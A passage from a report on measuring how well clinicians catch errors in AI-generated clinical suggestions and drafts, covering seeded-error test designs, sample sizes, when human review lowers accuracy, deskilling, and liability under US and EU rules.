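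In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8.0%, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that rate.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues allows the same calculation with real physicians. The physicians' first answers were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions, and CORA's were wrong in 92. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong in 3.7% of decisions. Both were wrong in 6.0%, which is 1.6 times as often.

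Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if this ratio is above 1.2. By their own figures, this threshold is too strict to be practical, because a clinician and model with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The counts are still useful because they show how often the model errs on cases that clinicians get right, where careful review is most likely to help, and how often both are wrong, where review is much less likely to help. However, they can't show what clinicians do after seeing a suggestion. Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model. Seeded errors greatly reduce the work needed for this second stage when the model is rarely wrong.

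### Planting the errors

To create each flawed suggestion, the hospital should take a real, verified suggestion from the model and change one thing. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends the same approach. Making a single change establishes in advance what the reviewer should catch, whereas counts of a model's natural errors vary widely depending on how strict the judge is.

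Four types of error cover much of what has gone wrong in earlier studies:

| Type | In a suggestion for an alert | In a drafted reply to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A made-up drug in a list of immunosuppressants | "Your ECG was normal", when the patient never had one |
| Inverted rule | Stop the live-vaccine warning for chemotherapy patients | Advice to keep taking a drug that the doctor has stopped |
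| Wrong population | An adult threshold in a children's alert | An adult dose for a six-year-old |
| Omission | A common drug missing from the list | No advice on when to seek urgent help |

A study protocol for AI-written discharge documents, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, also tracks contradictions within a document and simplifications that make instructions unsafe. In the Davis pilot, for example, the AI scribe simplified a conditional instruction about a medicine to "take for one month".

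The best errors to plant in the test are ones the model has made, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The hospital can collect them by running the model on past cases and having experts look for mistakes. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, about 1,200 suggestions would contain 24 errors.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox at Johns Hopkins where staff can try a model on real patient messages without touching the live record. Each message took about five seconds and cost at most about 4.4 cents. At that rate, generating 1,200 drafts would take less than two hours and cost at most about $53, far less than the experts' time to read them.

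The sandbox also had two problems that could spoil a test of reviewers. The software that hid patients' identities sometimes hid the names of medicines too, which would prevent a reviewer from catching a wrong drug. Clinicians who tried the system also wanted more information about the patient. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that AI judges needed the actual responses from the health record to detect errors that might not be visible in the final answer. Human reviewers probably need them too, so they should have the same access to the chart as they do at work.

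The test also needs a sound version of each flawed suggestion, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found that some models used as checkers labelled both the flawed note and its correct version as wrong. Models that do this can still score highly on standard measures.

Finally, a panel should rate how much harm each error could do. The Davis pilot's 0-to-5 scale is a reasonable start. Physicians gave a 1 to a note that attributed a comment about side effects to the patient instead of the clinician, and a 5 to a note that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

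The panel should agree on these ratings before the test, because experts often differ. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), annotators who judged decisions made by clinical AI systems agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it carried moderate or severe potential harm. A hospital that plants the errors already knows where they are, but its experts may still disagree about how serious they are.

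### Running the comparison

The test needs three conditions: no suggestion, the model's ordinary suggestion, and the same suggestion with a seeded error. Suppose 21 reviewers each work through 24 cases. The hospital can divide the reviewers into three groups of seven and rotate the conditions:

| | Cases 1–8 | Cases 9–16 | Cases 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No suggestion | Ordinary | Seeded error |
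| Group B | Ordinary | Seeded error | No suggestion |
| Group C | Seeded error | No suggestion | Ordinary |

Each reviewer sees every case once, in shuffled order, and across the group each case appears in every condition. An easy case or an unusually careful reviewer therefore can't skew the results towards one condition. The hospital can tell whether the tool helps by comparing reviewers' results with ordinary suggestions to their results with none. Comparing seeded errors with no suggestion shows how much harm a wrong suggestion does beyond the mistakes people make anyway, which Qazi and colleagues' first trial could not measure.

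Reviewers should know that suggestions can be wrong, as they would at work, but not how many errors have been seeded or where. The hospital should reveal the seeded errors afterwards. *Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. If reviewers catch far more errors when asked to look, they have the knowledge to find them but don't normally search for them, so more medical training would help little.

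Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument that clinicians can oversee AI effectively only if they know the system and have the time to assess its output, the authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. It is better to test clinicians on the screens they use at work, with a time limit based on how long reviews usually take. A test in a quiet room with no time limit would not measure how well they catch wrong suggestions in daily practice.

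Results from another hospital are no substitute for a hospital's own test. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, Angus, Khera and colleagues stress that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, the users' training and the setting.

The hospital should score what the reviewer produces, such as the sent message or the signed note, rather than her opinion of the suggestion. Assessors who don't know the study condition should record whether the seeded error is still there, whether the reviewer only deleted it or replaced it with the right content, and whether she introduced a new problem. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* includes a question about new problems in its scoring form.

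### How many errors to plant

To estimate the share of errors that reviewers miss, the number of decisions needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected miss rate and d is the acceptable margin of error, with 95% confidence. For a miss rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96.

That assumes the decisions are unrelated, but a careful reviewer tends to be careful throughout. If each reviewer sees m errors and the correlation between one reviewer's decisions is ρ, the hospital should multiply n by

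1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same reviewer, the design effect is 1.7, which raises the required sample from 96 to about 164 decisions, or 21 reviewers. The correlation is a guess until the hospital has run a pilot. If it were 0.3, the hospital would need 38 reviewers.

The alternative is to wait for the model to make mistakes. If 2% of ordinary suggestions are wrong, reviewers would have to work through 4,800 suggestions to encounter 96 errors, before allowing for correlation. Someone else would also have to check all 4,800 to find the errors.

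A test with 164 decisions is still modest. RSR counts only cases where the reviewer was right at first. If she is right at first three-quarters of the time, six of her eight seeded errors will count, and the hospital will need about 24 reviewers instead of 21. Results for each type of error will also be rough. With two errors of each type per reviewer, the margin of error for omissions alone would be about 16 points.

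The number of different errors also matters. The message simulation had only four, while the rotating design has 24, each shown to seven reviewers.

Eight errors are too few to judge one person. If two reviewers each miss half of all errors in the long run, one could easily miss two of the eight and the other six. Managers should use the test to judge the review process, not to rank staff. Staff who expect to be ranked might check every draft more carefully than usual on test day, then go back to normal afterwards.

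### Reporting the results

For advice, the hospital should report both RAIR, measured mostly on the ordinary suggestions, and RSR, measured mostly on those with seeded errors. Chanda and colleagues also want evaluations to report separately on the cases where the system is wrong. For drafts, the equivalent measures are the share of seeded errors that reviewers left in and the share of sound statements that they wrongly removed or changed.

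A simple miss rate counts a misattributed comment the same as a wrong dose. A harm-weighted rate divides the total severity of the errors that reviewers missed by the total severity of all the errors they were shown. Suppose a test has four errors with a severity of 1 and four with a severity of 5, for a total of 24. Reviewers who miss only the four minor errors have a miss rate of 50% but a harm-weighted rate of 17% (4/24). Reviewers who miss only two of the serious errors have a miss rate of 25% but a harm-weighted rate of 42% (10/24).

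Under these weights, five misattributed comments count as much as one wrong metformin instruction, which many clinicians would dispute. The hospital could use steeper weights, but it should choose them before it sees the results and also publish the unweighted counts.

### A better version of the alert study

A hospital could adapt the ChatGPT study by Liu and colleagues to test verification by having experts edit working copies of the alerts instead of rating suggestions.

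Each expert would edit three alerts in a test environment: one with no suggestions, one with the model's ordinary suggestions, and one with suggestions that contain an error planted by the researchers. Different experts would get the same alert in different conditions. The researchers would then run every edited alert on the same past patient records and count how often it fired for the wrong patients and how often it failed to fire when it should have.

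The figures below are invented. They show the live-vaccine alert running on 10,000 past vaccine orders, 200 of which should trigger it.

| Version of the rule | Needless alerts | Missed alerts | Total firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 60 | 440 |
| Edited without suggestions | 200 | 40 | 360 |
| Edited with ordinary suggestions | 180 | 25 | 355 |
| Edited with a seeded error that the expert left in | 150 | 75 | 275 |

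In the last row, the seeded error stops the alert from firing for chemotherapy patients. That version fires least often of the four, so a programme that counted only firings, as Clickbusters did, would rank it best.

To fill in such a table, clinicians have to decide whether the alert should have fired for a given patient. They don't need to read all 10,000 records. They can concentrate on those where the rules disagree, because a patient doesn't affect the difference between two rules if both fire or neither does. They also need a random sample of the records where no rule fired, to estimate how many patients were missed by every version. They shouldn't know which rule fired for which patient.

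The original alert was active when the past records were made, so some doctors will have seen it and cancelled the vaccine. Researchers therefore need every vaccine order that a doctor began, because completed vaccinations alone would leave out many of the patients for whom the alert worked. Even then, a patient who had chemotherapy at another hospital may look healthy in the data, and a test on past records can't show whether doctors would heed the new alert.

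It would also help to save each rule twice, once when the expert considers it ready to test and again after testing. If most seeded errors remain in the first version but are gone from the second, the hospital will know that its safety depends on the test environment and that cutting testing to save time would be a mistake.

This study would take a lot of expert time. Liu and colleagues report that Vanderbilt has more than 80 clinicians certified to build and maintain decision support. If 40 of them took part, with three edits each, and each edit took two hours, as the quicker Clickbusters reviews did, the study would take 240 hours. It would yield 40 decisions with seeded errors, for a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Several hospitals could share the work if their records and alerts are similar enough.

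### Would reviewers be as careful at work?

In the rotating design, half of the suggestions contain a seeded error, which may make reviewers more careful than they are at work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer made more checks when researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common. The experiment did not include human reviewers, but they would probably do something similar.

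The remedy is to vary the error rate. One group could see eight seeded errors among 16 suggestions and another could see eight among 80. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second, the hospital should expect them to miss an even larger share when errors are rarer still. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 21 reviewers in each group. At a minute per suggestion, each reviewer in the second group would also spend about an hour longer than those in the first. Few hospitals can spare 42 reviewers, so this test is better suited to researchers working across several sites.

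Simulations also lack the interruptions and time pressure of a clinic. After a simulation, a hospital can test the model silently, running it on current patients while clinicians don't see its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes how evaluators compare the hidden output with what happened. This comparison shows how often the model is wrong on the hospital's own patients, but not whether clinicians would have caught the mistakes. The hospital can plant these real mistakes in later tests.

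Multiplying the error rate from silent testing by the miss rate from the simulation predicts how many errors will get through after launch. If 2% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers miss half of the seeded errors, about 10 errors should get through per 1,000 suggestions. Auditors can check this prediction against a random sample of finished work after launch. If they find 25 per 1,000, the model's real mistakes are more frequent or harder to spot than expected, or busy reviewers are checking less carefully than they did in the test.

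The auditors need to compare notes with recordings and messages with charts, because what the clinician missed may not show in the note alone. They also need a large sample. If they check 300 pieces of work and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Amoei and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,000 cases to find ten instances of a harm that occurs in 1% of them.

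Most hospitals should keep seeded errors in the simulation and use audits for live work. Reviewers behave naturally in live work, but seeding errors there is unsafe unless something intercepts every error before it can affect a patient, and another busy person can't be relied on to do that. For messages, software could hold each seeded draft after the doctor presses "send" and release only a corrected version, though even this could delay a reply to a worried patient. Seeding errors in notes is riskier, because a colleague might read an invented allergy as soon as the doctor signs the note.

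### Keeping watch after launch

A test result applies only to the version of the model tested and the people who took part. Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after any material change to the model, and want named people to have the power to pause the tool. They point out that a model can become more accurate on average but less useful as a second check, if its remaining errors shift towards cases that clinicians also get wrong. Users may also learn to defer to the model. A hospital that tracked only the model's accuracy would miss both changes.

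Repeating the whole test after each update would be impractical if the vendor updates the model every few weeks. The hospital could instead run each new version on a fixed set of past cases, and bring the reviewers back only if the model's mistakes have changed in type or number. It could also repeat a small simulation once a year, with new errors, to see whether reviewers have become less careful.

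AHRQ advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reports, give staff a clear way to flag worrying output, and compare the tool's performance with the vendor's figures. Incident reports can reveal kinds of error that testers didn't think to plant, but they don't reliably show how often staff miss errors, because staff can report only what they notice.

### What reporting guidelines ask about human review

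Reporting guidelines tell researchers what to include when they write up a study. None of the three relevant guidelines requires a direct measure of how many wrong suggestions people catch.

The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline, published in 2022, covers small early trials of AI decision support in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its checklist. Under the checklist, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and, where relevant, whether the advice changed their minds. They should also report significant errors by users and the software, and how users' performance changed with practice. The checklist comes closest to what a hospital needs, but an agreement rate means little unless researchers report it separately for the system's correct and incorrect suggestions.

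Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They recommend that researchers report what expertise users needed, how the AI's output contributed to decisions, and what they found when they analysed "performance errors", or why they did no such analysis. These are the AI's errors, so a trial could follow the guideline fully without reporting whether clinicians caught them.

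*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for reporting the qualifications of the people who judged the output and how well they agreed, the intended level of human oversight, and the expertise that users need. The checklist has no item on whether the oversight works.

Researchers often leave out items that reporting guidelines already include. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues found that 19 glaucoma studies reported 30.3% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items and 84.7% of its general ones. Nine of the 19 were published before the guideline, so the omissions partly reflect earlier reporting practice. A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, found that studies reported a median of 3.5 out of 17 AI-specific items. None of the studies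 it reviewed reported whether any errors arose from the AI's recommendations or from users' mistakes.

Policy documents are clearer about the need for human review than about how to test it. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output, but calls the idea that they can reliably catch its errors "a fragile assumption". *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), also says that clinician review is not enough. It calls for institutional oversight, monitoring after launch and government-backed testing of how people and AI work together, but doesn't describe a test for reviewers.

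Research proposals from 2026 go further. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* recommends moving in stages from silent testing to comparative trials, and measuring outcomes such as "unsafe agreement" and "failed escalation". Amoei and colleagues make the most specific proposal, an audit that they have not yet tried in a hospital. No guideline sets an acceptable miss rate, so each hospital will have to choose its own, and should do so before it sees its reviewers' results.

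## Should an expert still check when the model scores higher alone, and who answers for missed errors?

A hospital that tests its reviewers may find that they make the model's output worse. If the model is usually right, a reviewer has many chances to overrule a correct answer by mistake. The hospital then has to decide whether its experts should keep checking everything and, if not, who will answer for the errors.

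### The case for less review

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%. The trial gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half had GPT-4 and half had only their usual resources, such as Google. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (95% interval 2 to 30). The researchers had transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used the model, so lack of use is unlikely to explain the group's lower score.

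The 92% is a median score on a marking scheme, not the share of diagnoses that GPT-4 got right. Graders gave marks for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which suits a model that can write a thorough answer in seconds. GPT-4 also answered only six cases, three times each, using a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to write their own. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with a customised version of GPT-4 scored within a few points of the model alone, so a better tool can close much of the gap.

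Microsoft's newer system, MAI-DxO, has a much bigger lead. It has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results Microsoft published in Science in October 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

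An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), was open to the objection that its 21 physicians, who averaged 20%, could not use any outside resources. The researchers imposed this rule partly to stop them finding the published cases online. The 36% matters because physicians in the Science study could use textbooks and the internet, as Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, and they were still far behind the model.

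However, the test suited the physicians poorly in other ways. Nori and colleagues had them type questions to a second language model, which held the case file and revealed a finding only when asked. If they ordered a medical test that the real patient never had, the model made up a plausible result. The physicians couldn't see or examine anyone. They were also generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not compare its system with specialist teams.

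The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the 33-point gap there is hard to dismiss. But Microsoft compared its system with physicians working separately, so the scores don't directly show what happens when a physician reviews the system's answer.

Breast screening provides some evidence that a health service can safely reduce human checking. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomised about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so reducing the workload doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers.

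Sánchez also cites a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In 900 people, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those who did not. These systems perform a narrow task on an image. A language model that drafts notes or advises on treatment can be wrong in many more ways, and a hospital should want trials of similar quality before it stops checking the model's output.

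Unaided doctors make more diagnostic errors than people sometimes assume. Sánchez quotes estimates that about 5% of American adults who see a doctor outside hospital experience a diagnostic error each year, around 12 million people, and that some 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled because of diagnostic errors in all settings. If a model could prevent a good part of that harm, a doctor who overruled it out of habit would serve her patients badly.

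### When checking lowers accuracy

Suppose the model is right with probability *a*. Reviewers turn a share *h* of its right answers into wrong ones, and a share *r* of its wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy after review is then

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting the model's own accuracy, *a*, gives the change that review makes:

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ah*.

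If *a* is Microsoft's 83%, and we guess that reviewers spoil 10% of right answers and correct 30% of wrong ones, then in every 100 cases they correct 5.1 answers and spoil 8.3. Accuracy falls by 3.2 points to 79.8%. The reviewers do net harm even though they are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by almost five to one.

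The guesses are close to what the physicians did in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. Their final answer was wrong in 10.4% of the cases CORA got right, mostly because they kept a wrong answer of their own, and right in 33.7% of the cases CORA got wrong. To do as well as CORA alone, they would have had to correct about 73% of its errors.

Those physicians were not allowed to look anything up outside CORA. A reviewer with the patient's chart and a drug reference would probably spoil fewer right answers and rescue more wrong ones. But the better the model, the harder it is for her to come out ahead:

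| Accuracy of the model alone | Wrong answers reviewers must rescue if they spoil 10% of right ones | Wrong answers reviewers must rescue if they spoil 2% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 49% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 95% | Impossible | 38% |
| 99% | Impossible | Impossible |

The formula doesn't include the reviewer's unaided score. A physician who would solve only 36% of the cases herself can still improve on a model that solves 83%, if she overrules it only when she has found something definite, such as an allergy in the chart that rules out the proposed drug. If that rule cut the share of right answers she changed to wrong ones from 10% to 5%, and she still corrected 30% of the model's wrong answers, her review would raise accuracy by about one percentage point instead of lowering it by about three. So the gap between Microsoft's system and the physicians is a good reason to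 change how physicians review its answers, but a weaker reason to stop them from reviewing.

A hospital could also send only the doubtful cases for review. Suppose the same model can identify the 20% of cases where it is right only half the time, and is right in about 91% of the rest. With the original reviewers, checking only those doubtful cases would raise overall accuracy from 83% to 85%, while checking everything would lower it to 79.8%. This assumes that the model, or some other check, can identify the doubtful cases, and that reviewers do as well on them as on the others. The second assumption is optimistic, since cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

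These calculations count every error equally. In the invented example, reviewers make 1.6 correct answers wrong for each wrong one they correct, so review would still reduce total harm if the errors they caught were, on average, more than 1.6 times as serious as the ones they introduced. For the dermatology physicians, the threshold is about 2.2. A hospital that scores its seeded errors for harm can work out whether its own review reduces total harm.

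### What an expert can still add

An expert may know things the model doesn't, which is the most obvious reason to keep her involved. TechSpot notes that a model that outperformed physicians at emergency room diagnosis did not process images, sounds or nonverbal cues. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid.

MAI-DxO weakens this argument a little because it can ask for missing information. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model wrongly attributed his illness to his antibiotics, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. It then confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. However, the patient's answers came from a language model instructed to answer truthfully from the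 case file, and a real patient might well have denied it.

In the Kenyan clinic, Njeri heard the heart murmur because she examined the baby with a stethoscope. People have to gather such facts and notice when the model's answer is based on wrong ones, but neither task requires an expert to redo the whole diagnosis. A reviewer with limited time might do best to check the model's input before its output.

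Two patients with the same suspicious lump may reasonably disagree about having a biopsy, and no diagnostic benchmark can show that either is wrong. Nori and colleagues accept that a practical system would have to consider discomfort, waiting times and the risks of each test. Patients' preferences are a good reason for somebody to talk to the patient before treatment, but a weaker reason to verify the model's diagnosis, since a doctor could have that conversation without re-examining it. Also, neither Goh and colleagues nor Microsoft measured whether doctors handle preferences better than a model would.

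Rare, severe errors are a better reason for keeping a check, because an average score hides them almost completely. Microsoft's grading scheme counted a diagnosis as wrong if it named the right general disease but the wrong cause, and also if it would probably lead to harmful care. A system could therefore keep its 83% while its mistakes became much more dangerous. The hard cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. In a clinic where most patients have colds or sore backs, that might be its most common serious mistake.

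Showing that a severe error is rare takes many cases. To be 95% confident that an error occurs in no more than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without one. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, it would need about 60,000 cases in which they found none. A hospital that loosens review after a run of checks that found no errors needs to allow for those its reviewers missed.

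Ordinary review may be poor at catching rare errors, because people probably become less attentive as errors get rarer. A separate check for each known danger, such as a rule that compares every proposed drug with the allergy list, would probably protect patients better than asking a tired doctor to read everything carefully.

Some failures don't show up in single cases. Sánchez describes an early-warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it on new data. It separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't with a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily tell that the model is poor overall, but an auditor with a few thousand results can.

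### Losing the skill to check

Experts may also get worse at a task once software does it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted such software and in 22.4% after routine use began.

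This is only one study, and it compared two periods instead of randomising anyone, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. It also concerns spotting things on a screen, and skill at diagnostic reasoning or editing alert logic may not fade at the same rate. In a separate randomised trial, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was running. A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill in return for that gain if the software hardly ever fails.

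This loss of skill is a bigger problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors to check the software, because the share of wrong answers they correct may shrink year by year unnoticed. Requiring a doctor to approve the output doesn't solve this. The doctors in the colonoscopy study carried out every procedure themselves and could ignore the highlighting, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If the effect is real, they needed practice without the software. A hospital could have clinicians do a small share of cases unaided, which would also keep its baseline for unaided performance up to date.

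### Putting the burden on doctors

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's assessment, her patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the endocrinologist may be liable.

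Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring clinicians to approve AI output moves responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. They point out that hospitals have borrowed the idea of human approval from engineering, and that clinicians must do this work when they are already at the limits of their time and attention.

Another problem in the example is that overriding the model takes more effort than accepting its suggestion. Accepting usually takes a click, while overriding means writing a paragraph and having a difficult conversation. A doctor under that pressure will overrule the model less often, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is very accurate, her average results might even improve, but she would catch fewer of the errors she is there to catch and would still be answerable for them.

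Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in JAMA, that people err and that their vigilance is an unreliable safeguard. They would still keep it, and they suggest ways to design tools so that it works better. Experiments since then mostly support their warning, but results for redesigned tools are more mixed.

Researchers led by Christopher Myers at Johns Hopkins think the arrangement places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, which summarises their article, says organisations are adopting AI much faster than lawmakers can write rules for it. Doctors have to judge when to defer to a system whose workings they can't see, and can be at fault for trusting it too much or too little. Myers and colleagues want hospitals to provide checklists, track which uses of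 AI turn out well, and let doctors practise on simulated patients.

They also cite research in which people consistently viewed physicians as the most liable party when AI contributed to a bad outcome, ahead of hospitals, vendors and regulators. This research measured opinion, and courts may divide the blame differently. But a doctor who expects to be blamed has a reason to practise defensively, whatever the courts decide.

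### What American and European rules require

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a tool can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

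The legal test is whether the software "is intended for the purpose of enabling" such a review, according to the statute quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

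The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, then replaced that version on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency made the first revision without asking for public comment. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

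Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation as a device. Cooley reports that the January revision dropped this requirement. The loss may be small, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did not resist wrong advice any better when they saw a list of diagnoses instead of one.

The revision also moved the FDA's discussion of automation bias to the condition on independent review. Cooley complains that the agency still supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the footnote, but there is now plenty of medical evidence the FDA could have cited. The National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. Considering urgency makes sense because a doctor who has to act within minutes can't do much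 checking.

The weakness of the American test is that a developer can meet it by showing the right information, whether or not clinicians catch errors with it. CORA's citations showed the basis for each answer about as directly as possible but did not reliably protect physicians from its mistakes. A developer could reasonably say that its software enables independent review even if a hospital finds that its doctors miss half of the errors. For exempt software, the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's, so it matters a good deal whether that review works.

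The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about the people doing the checking. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026). Developers must supply each system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and remain aware of automation bias, which *Article 14 human oversight* describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

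Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, examine the consequences of naming automation bias in law. Awareness of the bias may achieve little, since even Qazi and colleagues' AI-trained physicians were susceptible to wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised the bias. A developer could give every doctor a training video about it without anyone knowing whether the video helped.

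These duties have also been postponed. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, they start on 2 December 2027. The delay for stand-alone systems was longer mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Even then, Article 14 will cover only high-risk systems, and a tool that only drafts messages may not count as one.

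### Dividing the responsibility

Supporters of required review can reasonably reply that even an unreliable check catches some errors, and that a doctor at the bedside can stop a treatment that is going wrong, while a distant developer can't. Dropping the doctor's approval also wouldn't automatically make the developer liable. Unless the law changed at the same time, an injured patient might find that nobody was clearly responsible. European law also doesn't leave oversight entirely to doctors, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build systems that people can oversee.

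This is a good argument for keeping somebody with the authority and the time to say no. It doesn't follow that her signature shows the content is correct, or that she should answer for errors she had little chance of noticing. Doctors act on blood test results without repeating the tests by hand. They are expected to query a result that doesn't fit the patient, while the laboratory is responsible for the accuracy of its machines. Something similar could work for a language model, with the hospital testing and auditing its output in bulk and the doctor responsible for acting on errors she can see.

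The vendor would then be responsible for how often the model fails, for disclosing its known kinds of mistakes, and for warning hospitals before an update changes them. The hospital would be responsible for choosing the tool, giving reviewers enough time and access to the chart, and acting on its own test results. A doctor who prescribed a drug despite a plainly displayed allergy would still be at fault. But suppose 15 of a hospital's 20 physicians miss the same dangerous error in a simulation, as happened with the ketoacidosis message, and the hospital launches the tool anyway with no other safeguard. If a doctor later misses that error with a real patient, most of the responsibility should lie with the people who had seen the test results.
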